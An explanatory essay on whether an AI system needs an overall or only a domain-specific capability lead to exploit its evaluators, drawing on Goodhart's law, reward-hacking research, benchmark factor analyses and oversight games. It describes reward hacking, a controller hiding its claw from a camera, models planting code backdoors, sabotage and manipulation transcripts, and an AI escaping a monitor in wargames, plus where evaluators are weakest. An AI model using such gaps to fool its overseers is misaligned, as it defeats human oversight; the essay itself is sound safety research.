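# Does an AI system need to be more capable overall to exploit its evaluator, or only in one domain?

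## What is the difference between a general and a domain-specific capability gap?

Developers of AI systems depend on evaluators, which may be people, panels, tests or other AI models, to judge the systems' work. Evaluators can rarely measure what people want from the work, such as correct science or safe code, so they measure a proxy like a rating, a test result or a simple approval. A capability gap is a difference in ability between the system and its evaluator. In many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI, the system becomes more capable than the people who check it and can then exploit them, which means getting them to approve work they would reject if they fully understood it.

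"More capable" is ambiguous. A system might be better than its evaluator on average across everything the two can do, or it might be worse on average but better in some area where the evaluator is weak.

A recent dispute in physics comes close to the second situation. Late in 2025, the physicist Steve Hsu announced a paper in *Physics Letters B* about whether quantum theory could be nonlinear and still respect relativity. Hsu reports in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the main idea came from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, that he used separate model instances to generate and verify the steps, and that the journal accepted the result after peer review. Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, then found that the paper's central criterion tests the locality of the theory's Hamiltonian (the quantity that governs how a system changes over time) and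 cannot tell a nonlinear theory from a linear one. The physicists Gisin and Polchinski had identified the correct criterion thirty-five years earlier.

Referees are usually anonymous, but suppose this one was a good physicist who had never worked on nonlinear quantum theory. The referee may well have been better than GPT-5 at most of a physicist's job and still approved the paper, because the formalism was in order and the mistake was in the one area the referee didn't know. *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a blog post on the affair, quotes Oppenheim on papers that pass peer review "because they look technically correct". Physicists' comments about their own limits make the supposition plausible. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, Krys hesitates to comment on AI results outside his own speciality. *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It’s Wrong* tells readers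 with AI-assisted discoveries that its author, a physicist, is mostly the wrong person to check them.

If Oppenheim is right, the journal gave a false approval by accepting work that is wrong. Nothing suggests that GPT-5 was trying to get one, so the case shows only a weakness in the evaluator. An old idea from economics describes what happens when a system has a reason to exploit such a weakness.

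### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had moved in step with it. In most cases, the relationship then broke down (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*). The economist Charles Goodhart generalized this in 1975, writing that a pattern in past data is likely to break down once someone uses it to control the outcome. The popular version, from the 1990s, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

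Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, split the law into four mechanisms. Their setting has a regulator, who plays the part of the evaluator. The regulator wants states of the world with a high value of some goal G, cannot observe G, and so accepts every state whose proxy M reaches a threshold c. The proxy can then fail in four ways:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so whoever selects for high proxy scores also selects for lucky noise.
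- Extremal: strong selection pushes cases out of the range in which the proxy tracked the goal, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its design limits.
- Causal: the regulator raises the proxy by a route that does not touch the goal, much like carrying an umbrella to make it rain.
- Adversarial: an agent with a goal of its own acts on the proxy to serve that goal.

Arguments about AI catastrophe depend on the adversarial variant. In its simplest model, the regulator's proxy is M_R = G_R + X, where X is a feature unrelated to quality, such as polish. The agent knows this and, given its own goal G_A, favours states in which G_A · X is high. If X averages zero and is independent of G_A, that product is uncorrelated with G_A across all states, so the agent's preference doesn't appear to serve its goal. But the regulator keeps only the states with a high M_R, which tend to have a positive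 X. Among those states, a high G_A · X does mean a high G_A, so the regulator's selection ends up serving the agent's goal.

The agent in this model needs a different goal, knowledge of the proxy, and some influence over which states come up. The equations include no comparison of its ability with the regulator's. Human cases support this. In the 2000s, England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. According to Thomas and Uminsky, some hospitals responded by cancelling scheduled operations to free up staff, leaving patients queuing in ambulances, and putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients who answered a survey said they had been. The managers' knowledge of their own hospitals can explain this without assuming that they were cleverer than the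 health ministry.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The criticism is fair because the label covers both a manager with a stretcher and a superintelligent deceiver, who need very different abilities.

### Powerful at what?

The idea that the system must be superior to its evaluator comes from claims about when adversarial behaviour will appear, not from the definition. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write that the four variants tend to appear at "successively higher levels of optimization power", with the adversarial one last. This is because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over, and because adversaries that arise inside a system's own search will not arise until the search is strong enough. The wider problem they discuss is that of an agent handing its goals to a successor "much,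 much more intelligent" than itself, so the reader pictures an overseer who is less capable than the system in every domain. But optimization power measures only how hard the system searches, and a system that searches hard might still face a better-informed evaluator.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the best-known measurement of Goodhart's law in language models, makes the same assumption. It studies reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) to imitate it, and optimized language models to score well on the smaller ones. The true score first rose and then fell. They could explain this with the first three variants of Goodhart's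 law, and they set the fourth aside because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They warned that the trends might break once models are powerful enough.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a model's general size had little effect on how far it exploited its evaluator. When they replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion and kept the evaluator fixed, the larger model gave better answers overall, but the gap between its proxy score and its true score, which they read as a sign of how far it exploited the proxy, hardly changed. This is weak evidence because they compared only two sizes, in a setting without strategic behavior.

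A footnote in the same paper is harder to reconcile with the remark. It mentions a robot hand that learned from human feedback only to *appear* to grasp a ball. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how such a trick works. A model had to manipulate objects with a claw while a human judged it, and it learned to place the claw between the camera and the object. The judge was more capable than the model in every ordinary sense.

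The controller found the trick by trial and error and had no model of the judge, so this was arguably not a strategy. Real adversarial behaviour probably also requires the ability to model an evaluator and plan around it. But that is one ability among many, and a system could be good at it while being poor at a great deal else.

Some research still treats capability as one number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that systems adapt to their evaluators most visibly when the evaluator is the weaker party. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) is an especially clear example, because it divides the *quality* of work into N dimensions, of which an evaluator covers only K, but doesn't divide capability in the same way. It proves that, under its assumptions, an agent that responds at all to the evaluation will put too little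 effort into the dimensions the evaluator doesn't cover. The proof doesn't require the agent to be more capable than the evaluator. The paper then conjectures, with what it acknowledges is only a partial proof, that the agent starts to degrade the evaluation itself beyond a single capability threshold, B*. Capability here is one quantity, the agent's total budget of effort. The conjecture doesn't rule out a system that is past the threshold in chemistry and far short of it in law.

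### An example with three domains

We can describe capability as a list of scores, one for each domain. The scores below are invented and are out of 100, on tests that are equally hard for the AI system and its evaluator. The evaluator's scores measure its ability to judge work in a domain, which may differ from its ability to do that work.

| Domain | Evaluator | System | System minus evaluator |
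|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 85 | 70 | −15 |
| Contract law | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Protein chemistry | 45 | 65 | +20 |
| Average | 70 | 65 | −5 |

The general gap is the system's average score across many domains minus the evaluator's. Here it is −5, so the evaluator leads overall. The system has a local edge in any domain where it outscores the evaluator, whatever the general gap. Here it has a 20-point edge in protein chemistry. In symbols, if s_d and e_d are the system's and evaluator's scores in domain d, the general gap is the average of s_d − e_d over all domains, and the system has a local edge wherever s_d − e_d is above zero.

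A system that leads its evaluator on average must also lead in at least one domain. The reverse is not true, since the table shows that a system can lead in one domain without leading on average. A system with a general lead may also be ahead only in domains where nobody has asked it to do any work. For example, a system that scored 95, 90 and 40 would lead this evaluator by 5 points on average but still trail it in protein chemistry.

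The general gap also depends on how the domains are weighted. If four fifths of the work to be judged is protein chemistry and the rest splits evenly between the other two domains, the weighted scores are 65 for the system and 52.5 for the evaluator. The evaluator goes from leading to trailing by 12.5 points, although no domain score has changed. A domain-specific gap similarly depends on how broadly the domain is defined. A referee with a high score in "physics" may have a low one in "nonlinear quantum field theory", and a test of physics as a whole will not reveal that. How much real scores vary between domains has to be measured.

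Even the most detailed list of scores would not show an evaluator's blind spots, which are the kinds of error it regularly fails to notice. An evaluator can have a blind spot even in a domain where it is much more capable than the system it evaluates. For example, the essay-grading software that Thomas and Uminsky discuss scores features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. It gives good marks to gibberish that a computer program has assembled at random from sophisticated words, although the program has no ability to write essays.

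*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) begins to test whether a model needs to be more capable overall to exploit its evaluator, using small language models. Wang trained two models on grade-school mathematics, with another model as the judge and the judge's approval as the only reward. The judge was at least as large as the model it judged in 11 of 12 pairings. In all 11, approval rose, but accuracy on new problems never improved by more than 4 percentage points on average. In one run, a judge with nearly five times as many parameters as the model it judged accepted a neatly presented solution whose last line gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

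Wang also asked whether the size of the judge's lead determines how quickly it is fooled. In one comparison that he had specified in advance, the judge with the *larger* lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. How deeply a judge was fooled correlated with how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones. Wang acknowledges that twelve pairings are too few to formally separate this explanation from the size of the lead, and both of the models he trained were weak. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an evaluator is safe as long as it is stronger than the model it judges.

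### Where a local edge comes from

A system can have an advantage over its evaluator in a domain for four different reasons, and people tend to describe all four as differences in capability.

A domain-specific gap can be in skill, where the system can carry out a derivation or trace a program that the evaluator cannot follow. It can also be in knowledge, since the evaluator may have all the skill required and simply lack a fact. For example, a referee who had read Gisin and Polchinski would not have needed to be any better at physics to stop Hsu's paper.

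The gap can also be in access to information. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a model writes that it will read each file individually, then either does so or fetches all the files in one batch. The text is the same in both cases, and nine human raters who had only the text could not reliably tell which had happened. Greater intelligence would not have helped them, because they needed a record of the model's actions. The claw in front of the camera and the English hospitals are also examples of a gap in information.

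The last source is limited time and attention. An evaluator might be able to catch any given error but not have time to check everything. In Wang and Huang's simple model of systems that use software tools, each tool adds at least one thing to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 20 tools give at least 210. An evaluator with just enough time to check the 55 could check at most 110 of the 210 if their time doubled along with the number of tools.

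Only skill and knowledge are capability in the ordinary sense. They would show up in a test of ability, given the right questions, and in a table like the one above. Access and attention would appear in neither, because they depend on the arrangement between the two parties. A second camera or a larger budget can change them without changing either party's ability.

Whether a system must be "more capable" to exploit its evaluator depends on three questions. The first is whether a general gap is necessary, or whether a system that is less capable on average can still exploit its evaluator. The second is whether a general gap is sufficient, or whether an evaluator that is behind overall can still resist exploitation in the domain where the work lies. The third is whether a local edge is sufficient, such as the 20-point lead in protein chemistry. If a local edge is always sufficient, then a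 general gap is also sufficient, because every general lead includes a local edge, but it is not necessary, because a system can have a local edge without a general lead. If a local edge is sufficient only sometimes or never, the other two questions remain open.

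## Is an AI system's lead over its evaluators even across domains?

If an AI system's lead over its evaluator were the same size in every domain, it would not matter whether exploiting the evaluator required a lead overall or in only one domain. A system that was behind on average would be behind everywhere. On benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, the lead is fairly even across domains when the evaluator is another AI model, but not when the evaluator is a person.

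### How far one number describes AI models

Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in a table of test scores can be captured by a single number. Suppose many models have taken a programming test and a chemistry test, and we plot each model as a point, with its programming score on the horizontal axis and its chemistry score on the vertical axis. If the models that are good at one are usually good at the other, the points form a long, thin cloud that rises to the right. The first component is the line along which the points spread out most, and the second is at right angles to it. If the tests are on the same scale and have a positive correlation of r, the first component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance (the usual measure of spread), so a correlation of 0.8 gives 90%. The method is the same with forty benchmarks, but the cloud has forty dimensions.

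If two models differ only on the first component, the one that scores higher on it does better on both tests. If the weaker model does better in one area, that advantage has to come from the later components.

Factor analysis treats a model's score on a benchmark as λ·g + u. The general factor, g, is an ability the model uses on every benchmark, λ is how strongly this benchmark depends on g, and u is everything specific to the benchmark, including luck. Researchers often report how much of the *common* variance a factor explains, which leaves out u. That figure can mislead anyone looking for a lead in a single domain, because u is one of the places where such a lead would show up.

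*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second was only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at long computer tasks and poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

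Other researchers have found a more dominant first component. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance. With each benchmark rescaled to have a variance of 1, the second component had a variance of 0.91, well below the 1.57 that Zhu required before counting it as more than chance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks and also found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance.

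The two higher figures both come from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, so they are not independent. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it. Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks is more varied, which may be why its figure is lower. These percentages depend on which benchmarks are included, so none of them applies to AI models in general.

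The correlation between benchmark scores also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. It warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations, since a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date from every score, the factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall at all. An AI evaluator is often about as old as the system it judges, so the correlation among models of the same age is more relevant, and it is probably lower.

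Even with a correlation of 0.73, one model can often lead another on one benchmark and trail it on the other. If scores follow a bell curve, this happens in about 23% of pairs of models. With a correlation of 0.68, it happens in about 25%.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) show where the exceptions are in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*. They used 4,272 models' answers to 13,232 multiple-choice questions in 56 subjects from the MMLU test. They estimated each model's ability in each subject, then looked for the general ranking that was closest on average to all 56. In 40 subjects, the ranking correlated with the general one at 0.98 or higher. A few subjects had very different rankings, as the selection below shows. The middle column measures the angle between the subject's scores and the general ones, where 0 is a perfect match.

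| Subject | Sine of the angle | Rank correlation with the general ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Professional law | 0.080 | 0.993 |
| High school mathematics | 0.380 | 0.886 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.535 | 0.847 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.562 | 0.901 |
| Global facts | 0.572 | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.749 | 0.442 |

A developer who chose an AI judge from the top of the general ranking would get a good judge of psychology answers but possibly a mediocre judge of college mathematics. By the same bell-curve calculation, a correlation of 0.442 means more than a third of pairs reverse their order.

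Both ends of this table may be unreliable. The method pulls each subject towards the general ranking, which creates some of the agreement, although the raw scores also agree closely, with a median correlation of 0.916 between subjects. At the other end, the college mathematics ranking is probably partly noise, because the median model had only 7 billion parameters and small models probably guess many of the answers. About 98% of the models were community variants of a few originals, so today's leading models might show a different pattern.

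Zhu's data also contain some domain-specific structure, although his test for extra factors found none. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the others. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a single average explained 77% of the variation and a set of three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better only with linear prediction methods, and the single average did better with methods based on decision trees. The effect is small, but like Claudiness, it suggests that a single number summarizes differences among AI models well but not completely.

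### Why the factor exists matters for local edges

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, there are many abilities that each take separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers therefore work on them all.

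Some AI systems have advanced in a single domain and others in many at once. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word of web text, overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

Benchmark scores look much the same under either explanation. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic focused on agentic coding (programming in which the model works through a long task by itself) and this did not also produce exceptional results in advanced mathematics. It considers the large sums developers spend on specialised training data better evidence, but acknowledges that such training might still generalise widely.

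Epoch AI doesn't discuss evaluators here, but the two explanations lead to different expectations about them. If the deep explanation is right, an AI system that trails an AI evaluator overall should trail it in nearly every domain. Any leads it did have would be small and accidental, and a developer could guard against them by using a stronger evaluator. If the contingent explanation is right, a system can lead in any domain where one developer has invested and another hasn't. A developer could give a system a large lead in chemistry without intending to overtake its evaluator in anything else. Developers could help defend against this by training an evaluator to be strong in chemistry alone.

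If the contingent explanation is right, the general factor is also a less reliable guide to ability outside the benchmarks. Developers work on the abilities that customers pay for and that benchmarks measure. Nobody has much reason to train a model or a judge to spot errors in nonlinear quantum theory, so a high general score may be weak evidence that either can do it.

### A single factor among models does not include people

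A dominant general factor doesn't imply that humans are somewhere on the same line, at a point that models either have or haven't passed. Both statistical methods look at differences *between* the test-takers in the data, and they begin by subtracting the average score on each benchmark. If every model is much better at chemistry than at visual puzzles, this subtraction removes any sign of it.

Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 in chemistry and 10, 20 and 30 on visual puzzles. A single factor explains 100% of the variance in their scores, because each model is exactly 10 points above the last on both tests. A person who scores 45 in chemistry and 95 on the puzzles does worse than all three models in chemistry but better than all three on the puzzles, so no value of that factor matches both of the person's scores.

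Haznitrama and colleagues provide a real case of this, since they report both a strong general factor and a comparison with people. They adapted three psychological tests for ten models. In one, Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out which piece completes a pattern. People got about 81% right when the patterns were pictures and about 44% when they were strings of symbols, whereas models tended to do better with text than with pictures. In another, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid looking in the same box twice. People who could see a record of their earlier moves made almost no mistakes, but several models with the same record scored close to zero on the harder picture version.

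Haznitrama and colleagues also measured whether each model did well in the same conditions where people did well. For eight of the ten models, the correlation was near zero or negative. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it was 0.72 and 0.79, about as high as the typical agreement between two people. Only eleven people took part in the main comparison, so the exact figures mean little. The two exceptions were among the strongest models, so the mismatch may be shrinking as models improve.

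### Placing people and models on four axes

An index from September 2026 is meant to put people and models on the same scales. Its developers had already built a version with a single scale, but to do so they had to drop eight benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for models, including the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Those benchmarks were most of the evidence against ranking people and models on one scale.

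The newer version gives every test-taker four abilities, a₁ to a₄, and gives every benchmark four weights, w₁ to w₄, for how much it draws on each. The expected score is

f + (1 − f) · S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d),

where d is the benchmark's difficulty, f is the score from pure guessing (0.25 on a test with four options), and S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The developers didn't choose the abilities in advance. They let the scores determine them, then named each after the benchmarks that depended on it most. Nine groups of people, from "average human" to "committee of domain experts", went into the calculation as if they were additional models. The four-axis version was much better than a single scale at predicting scores that the developers had held back.

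| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract or visual puzzles | Above average people, about level with skilled generalists, below domain experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Specialist biology, chemistry and physics questions; research mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks and freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
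| Legacy question answering | Older reading and general-knowledge tests | Unclear, because leading models have not taken the tests that define it |

If these positions are right, the size and even the direction of the gap depend on the domain. A skilled generalist evaluating a leading model is far behind it in science and roughly equal to it in fluid intelligence and agentic capabilities. A domain expert is still ahead of the model on puzzles.

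These positions are uncertain because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, the calculation did not produce a single answer until the developers added assumptions, such as that domain experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs arrived at a second solution that fits the scores equally well. In that solution, leading models are still below the average person on fluid intelligence and are close to passing every human group on agentic tasks. Models lead in science and trail experts on puzzles in both solutions, so the lead is uneven either way, but the solutions differ on who is ahead on long practical tasks. The data excludes models released since August, and the developers expect models to reach the level of domain experts on the puzzle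 axis by spring 2027.

The lead in science reflects knowledge more than skill. On a set of chemistry questions about dangerous substances, the best model scored 81% and chemists with doctorates scored 43%. These tests reward remembering facts from across a whole field, which no chemist does as well as a model that has read most of the literature. Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on this axis, including models that nobody would trust to do research. Greater knowledge can still help a system exploit an evaluator, as the case of Hsu's paper suggests, but an evaluator with enough time can look facts up.

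The "domain expert" is also a composite of several people. The developers took biology scores from biologists, chemistry scores from chemists and some of the mathematics scores from a student with three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A real evaluator matches at most one of these people. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, people with doctorates scored 81% in their own field and 22% outside it, which is worse than guessing. Combining the experts makes human ability look much more even across domains than it is, which hides many of the domains in which a particular evaluator is weak.

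### Crowd raters and GPT-5-mini

The four-axis index collects scores from different studies, whereas *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people and a model on the same questions. The researchers took 1,886 items from nine sources and recruited 420 people online, with three to five people answering each item. They also had GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answer each item twenty times and used its most common answer. The table shows the share of correct answers on the held-out test items, using the majority vote as the human answer.

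| Source | Task | People | GPT-5-mini | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% | +32 |
| GPQA Diamond | Specialist science | 44.3% | 68.2% | +24 |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% | +19 |
| FACTS Search | Finding facts online | 69.4% | 86.7% | +17 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 81.7% | 98.3% | +17 |
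| SHADE-Arena | Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 42.2% | 57.8% | +16 |
| Web of Lies | Spotting an assistant that argues for a wrong answer | 73.3% | 81.7% | +8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% | +7 |
| Hidden Agenda | Spotting an assistant that manipulates its user | 83.3% | 81.7% | −2 |

GPT-5-mini has a large overall lead over these raters, but the lead is far from even across domains, ranging from roughly zero to 32 points. The model leads in every domain except one, where people judged 50 of 60 transcripts correctly and the model judged 49.

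In most of these tasks, the test-taker answers a question, whereas an evaluator has to judge what someone else has done. Only the three tests of deception resemble an evaluator's job. Across their 184 items, people judged about 66% correctly and the model about 73%. On the other items, excluding SimpleQA, people got 46% right and the model 68%. The model's lead was about 8 points at judging conduct and 22 points at answering questions. The number of transcripts is small, but the comparison suggests that a model's lead on ordinary benchmarks may overstate its lead in evaluation.

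Neither the people nor the model were good at spotting sabotage in the SHADE-Arena transcripts. About two thirds of the transcripts contained successful sabotage, so a judge who called every one suspicious would have done better than both. The way the transcripts were labelled may partly explain these poor results. Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as innocent if the agent finished its ordinary task but did not complete the harmful one, so the innocent group could include agents that attempted sabotage and failed.

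Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people and the model could do better together. This gain, called complementarity, is possible only if they make different mistakes. On 8.9% of items, the people were right and the model was wrong. Always choosing correctly between their answers would therefore have raised accuracy to about 78%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The best practical rule, which used the people's answer only when their confidence was high and the model's was low, reached 69.3%. That is about four more correct answers out of 952 than the model alone, and the study was far too small to tell whether such a difference was real.

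The rule failed because the model's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. In the tests of deception, confidence separated the model's right judgements from its wrong ones no better than chance. The mistakes did have a pattern, though. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation while the model noticed technical threats. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed things that resembled everyday fraud, while the model noticed sabotage inside routine operations. So the human raters had small advantages in particular areas, but nobody could tell in advance when to rely on those advantages.

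Showing people the model's work raised their accuracy only to about the model's own level. On 122 items where the model was unsure, individual raters got 28.4% right alone and 38.3% right after seeing the model's two most likely answers with explanations, against 37.7% for the model. They improved by 17 points where the model was right and by 5 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong, so they mostly learned to agree with it. Another method split each question into parts and gave people the parts that the model was unsure of. This helped with long texts and online searches but failed completely on deception. The model split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, so the raters were never asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

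These raters were members of the public with some experience of checking AI output, not experts. They could search the web and use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Xu and colleagues chose the datasets partly because there was evidence that AI outperforms laypeople on them, so the average lead of 19 points reflects the choice of tests as well as the model's ability. Specialists would probably have done much better on GPQA Diamond, where the doctorate holders scored 81% in their own fields. That is above GPT-5-mini's 68% but below the 95% of the best model in the four-axis index.

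### The gap depends on who is evaluating

A leading model is already better than crowd raters at most of what they might have to judge, so it makes little practical difference whether exploiting them takes a general lead or a lead in only one domain.

An AI system's lead over expert human evaluators is mostly limited to particular domains. A software engineer may be better than a model at planning a large project but worse at recalling the details of an unfamiliar library, and probably knows less than the model on nearly every question about protein chemistry. Whether the model is ahead "overall" depends on how one weights these domains, and there is too little evidence about long practical tasks to settle it. The model's lead is most certain outside the expert's own speciality, and experts will often have to work outside theirs when they evaluate a system that can work in any field.

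When the evaluator is also an AI model, the gap between it and the system is usually more even across domains. A much stronger model probably leads in most domains, so a system judged by one should have an advantage in only a few. Those advantages matter more when the two models are about equally capable overall, as when a developer uses one leading model to judge another, because differences in training then determine which one is ahead in each domain.

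Similar profiles create a separate problem, because a judge that is strong and weak in the same areas as the system may also miss the same errors. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. Benchmark scores can't show how often this happens, because two models with the same score may have missed the same questions or entirely different ones.

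## How well does general ability predict success against an evaluator?

Benchmarks measure how well a system and its evaluator each answer questions, but not whether the system can exploit the evaluator. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tested this with games between language models, in which the overseen system (the "Houdini") tries to defeat oversight while its evaluator (the "Guard") tries to prevent it. The paper measured how closely each side's results followed its general ability.

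### From general ability to a chance of winning

An Elo rating is a score for players of a game, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected chance of winning. If the evaluator has a rating of E_G and the system has a rating of E_H, the evaluator's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

If the system and the evaluator have equal ratings, the evaluator has a 50% chance of winning. Its chance falls to 24% if the system is 200 points ahead and to 9% if the system is 400 points ahead. In effect, every player has a strength, and the odds of winning are the ratio of the two strengths. A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength, a convention taken from chess. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding the same number to every rating changes no prediction, as *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) points out.

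Engels and colleagues paired models as system and evaluator in each game and recorded how often each side won. From these results, they gave every model two ratings per game, one as the evaluator and one as the system. A model can therefore have a high rating for detecting deception and a low one for deceiving.

For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They then assumed that a model's rating in a game depends on its general rating, g, in three stages:

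- Floor: below some general rating g₁, a model can't really play the game, and small improvements make no difference. A toddler never wins at chess.
- Slope: between g₁ and a higher rating g₂, each extra point of general rating adds α points to the rating in the game.
- Ceiling: above g₂, more ability adds nothing. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw.

On the sloping part, the formula is E_d = E₁ + α(g − g₁), where E_d is the rating in the game, E₁ is the floor and α is the slope. With a slope of 1, a general lead carries over to the game in full. With a slope of 0.5, a 400-point general lead becomes a 200-point lead in the game, which reduces the odds of winning from ten to one to about three to one.

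A slope of zero means that a model's general ability has no effect on its results in the game. A flat line can be high or low, and when it is high, models will often beat the evaluator whatever their general ability. A line can also look flat because all the tested models were below the floor or above the ceiling, so models outside the tested range might behave differently.

Engels and colleagues first tested the model on a counting game in which players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The game has a perfect strategy, since whoever reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next number in that series, up to 21. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings showed all three stages, with a ceiling once the models had found the strategy. Some weaker models did not fit the curve. Engels and colleagues suggest this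 might be because Arena ratings partly reflect people's preferences rather than ability.

### Results from the four games

General ability helped the evaluators more than the system in Mafia, a party game. One player is secretly the Mafia and eliminates a villager each night, and by day everyone discusses whom to vote out. The system played the Mafia and the evaluators played the villagers. Both sides did better with higher general ratings, but the villagers improved more for the same increase in rating, so they gain the advantage if both sides improve equally in general ability.

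In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability barely helped the system against its evaluator. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge picks one. The judge's rating rose with general ability on three of the four sets of questions and was mostly flat on the other. The debaters' ratings stayed flat, as Engels and colleagues expected. Both debaters count as the overseen side, so a more capable debater arguing for the false answer also faces a more capable opponent, which can expose it.

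In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, another plays the monitor, and a narrator (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) decides what happens. More capable models won more often as the monitor but not as the escaping AI. Engels and colleagues suggest that this may be because all the models used similar strategies. The narrator may also have been unable to distinguish an excellent plan from a decent one, which would partly explain why more capable models didn't escape more often. Telling the narrator to be strict made no significant difference.

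General ability helped the system more in Backdoor Code, where the system plants a hidden flaw in a program and the evaluator reviews the program. To win, the system must produce a program that passes its original tests, fails on an input the system has chosen, and does not make the evaluator suspicious. The system's performance rose steeply with general ability, while the evaluator's barely changed.

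This is the most worrying of the four results. The more capable models succeeded more often because they were better programmers, so the flaws they planted were more likely to work. Evaluators were no more likely to miss a working flaw when it came from a stronger model, so the result doesn't show that more capable models are better at deception. The flaws only had to pass automated tests, and many would have been obvious to a human reader.

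Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points ahead in general rating:

| Game | Effect of general ability on the system | Effect on the evaluator | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Helps | Helps more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Almost none | Helps | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Helps a lot | Helps slightly | 10.0% |
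| Wargames | Almost none | Helps | 9.4% |

These estimates are for *nested* oversight, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose both slopes are 1 and evaluators have a 400-point advantage when the two sides are equally capable. One step across a gap of 400 succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 each succeed 76% of the time, or 58% together. Three equal steps succeed 56% of the time together, so two steps are best. The estimates in the table use the best number of steps for each game. A single overseer facing the whole gap would do no better, and might do worse.

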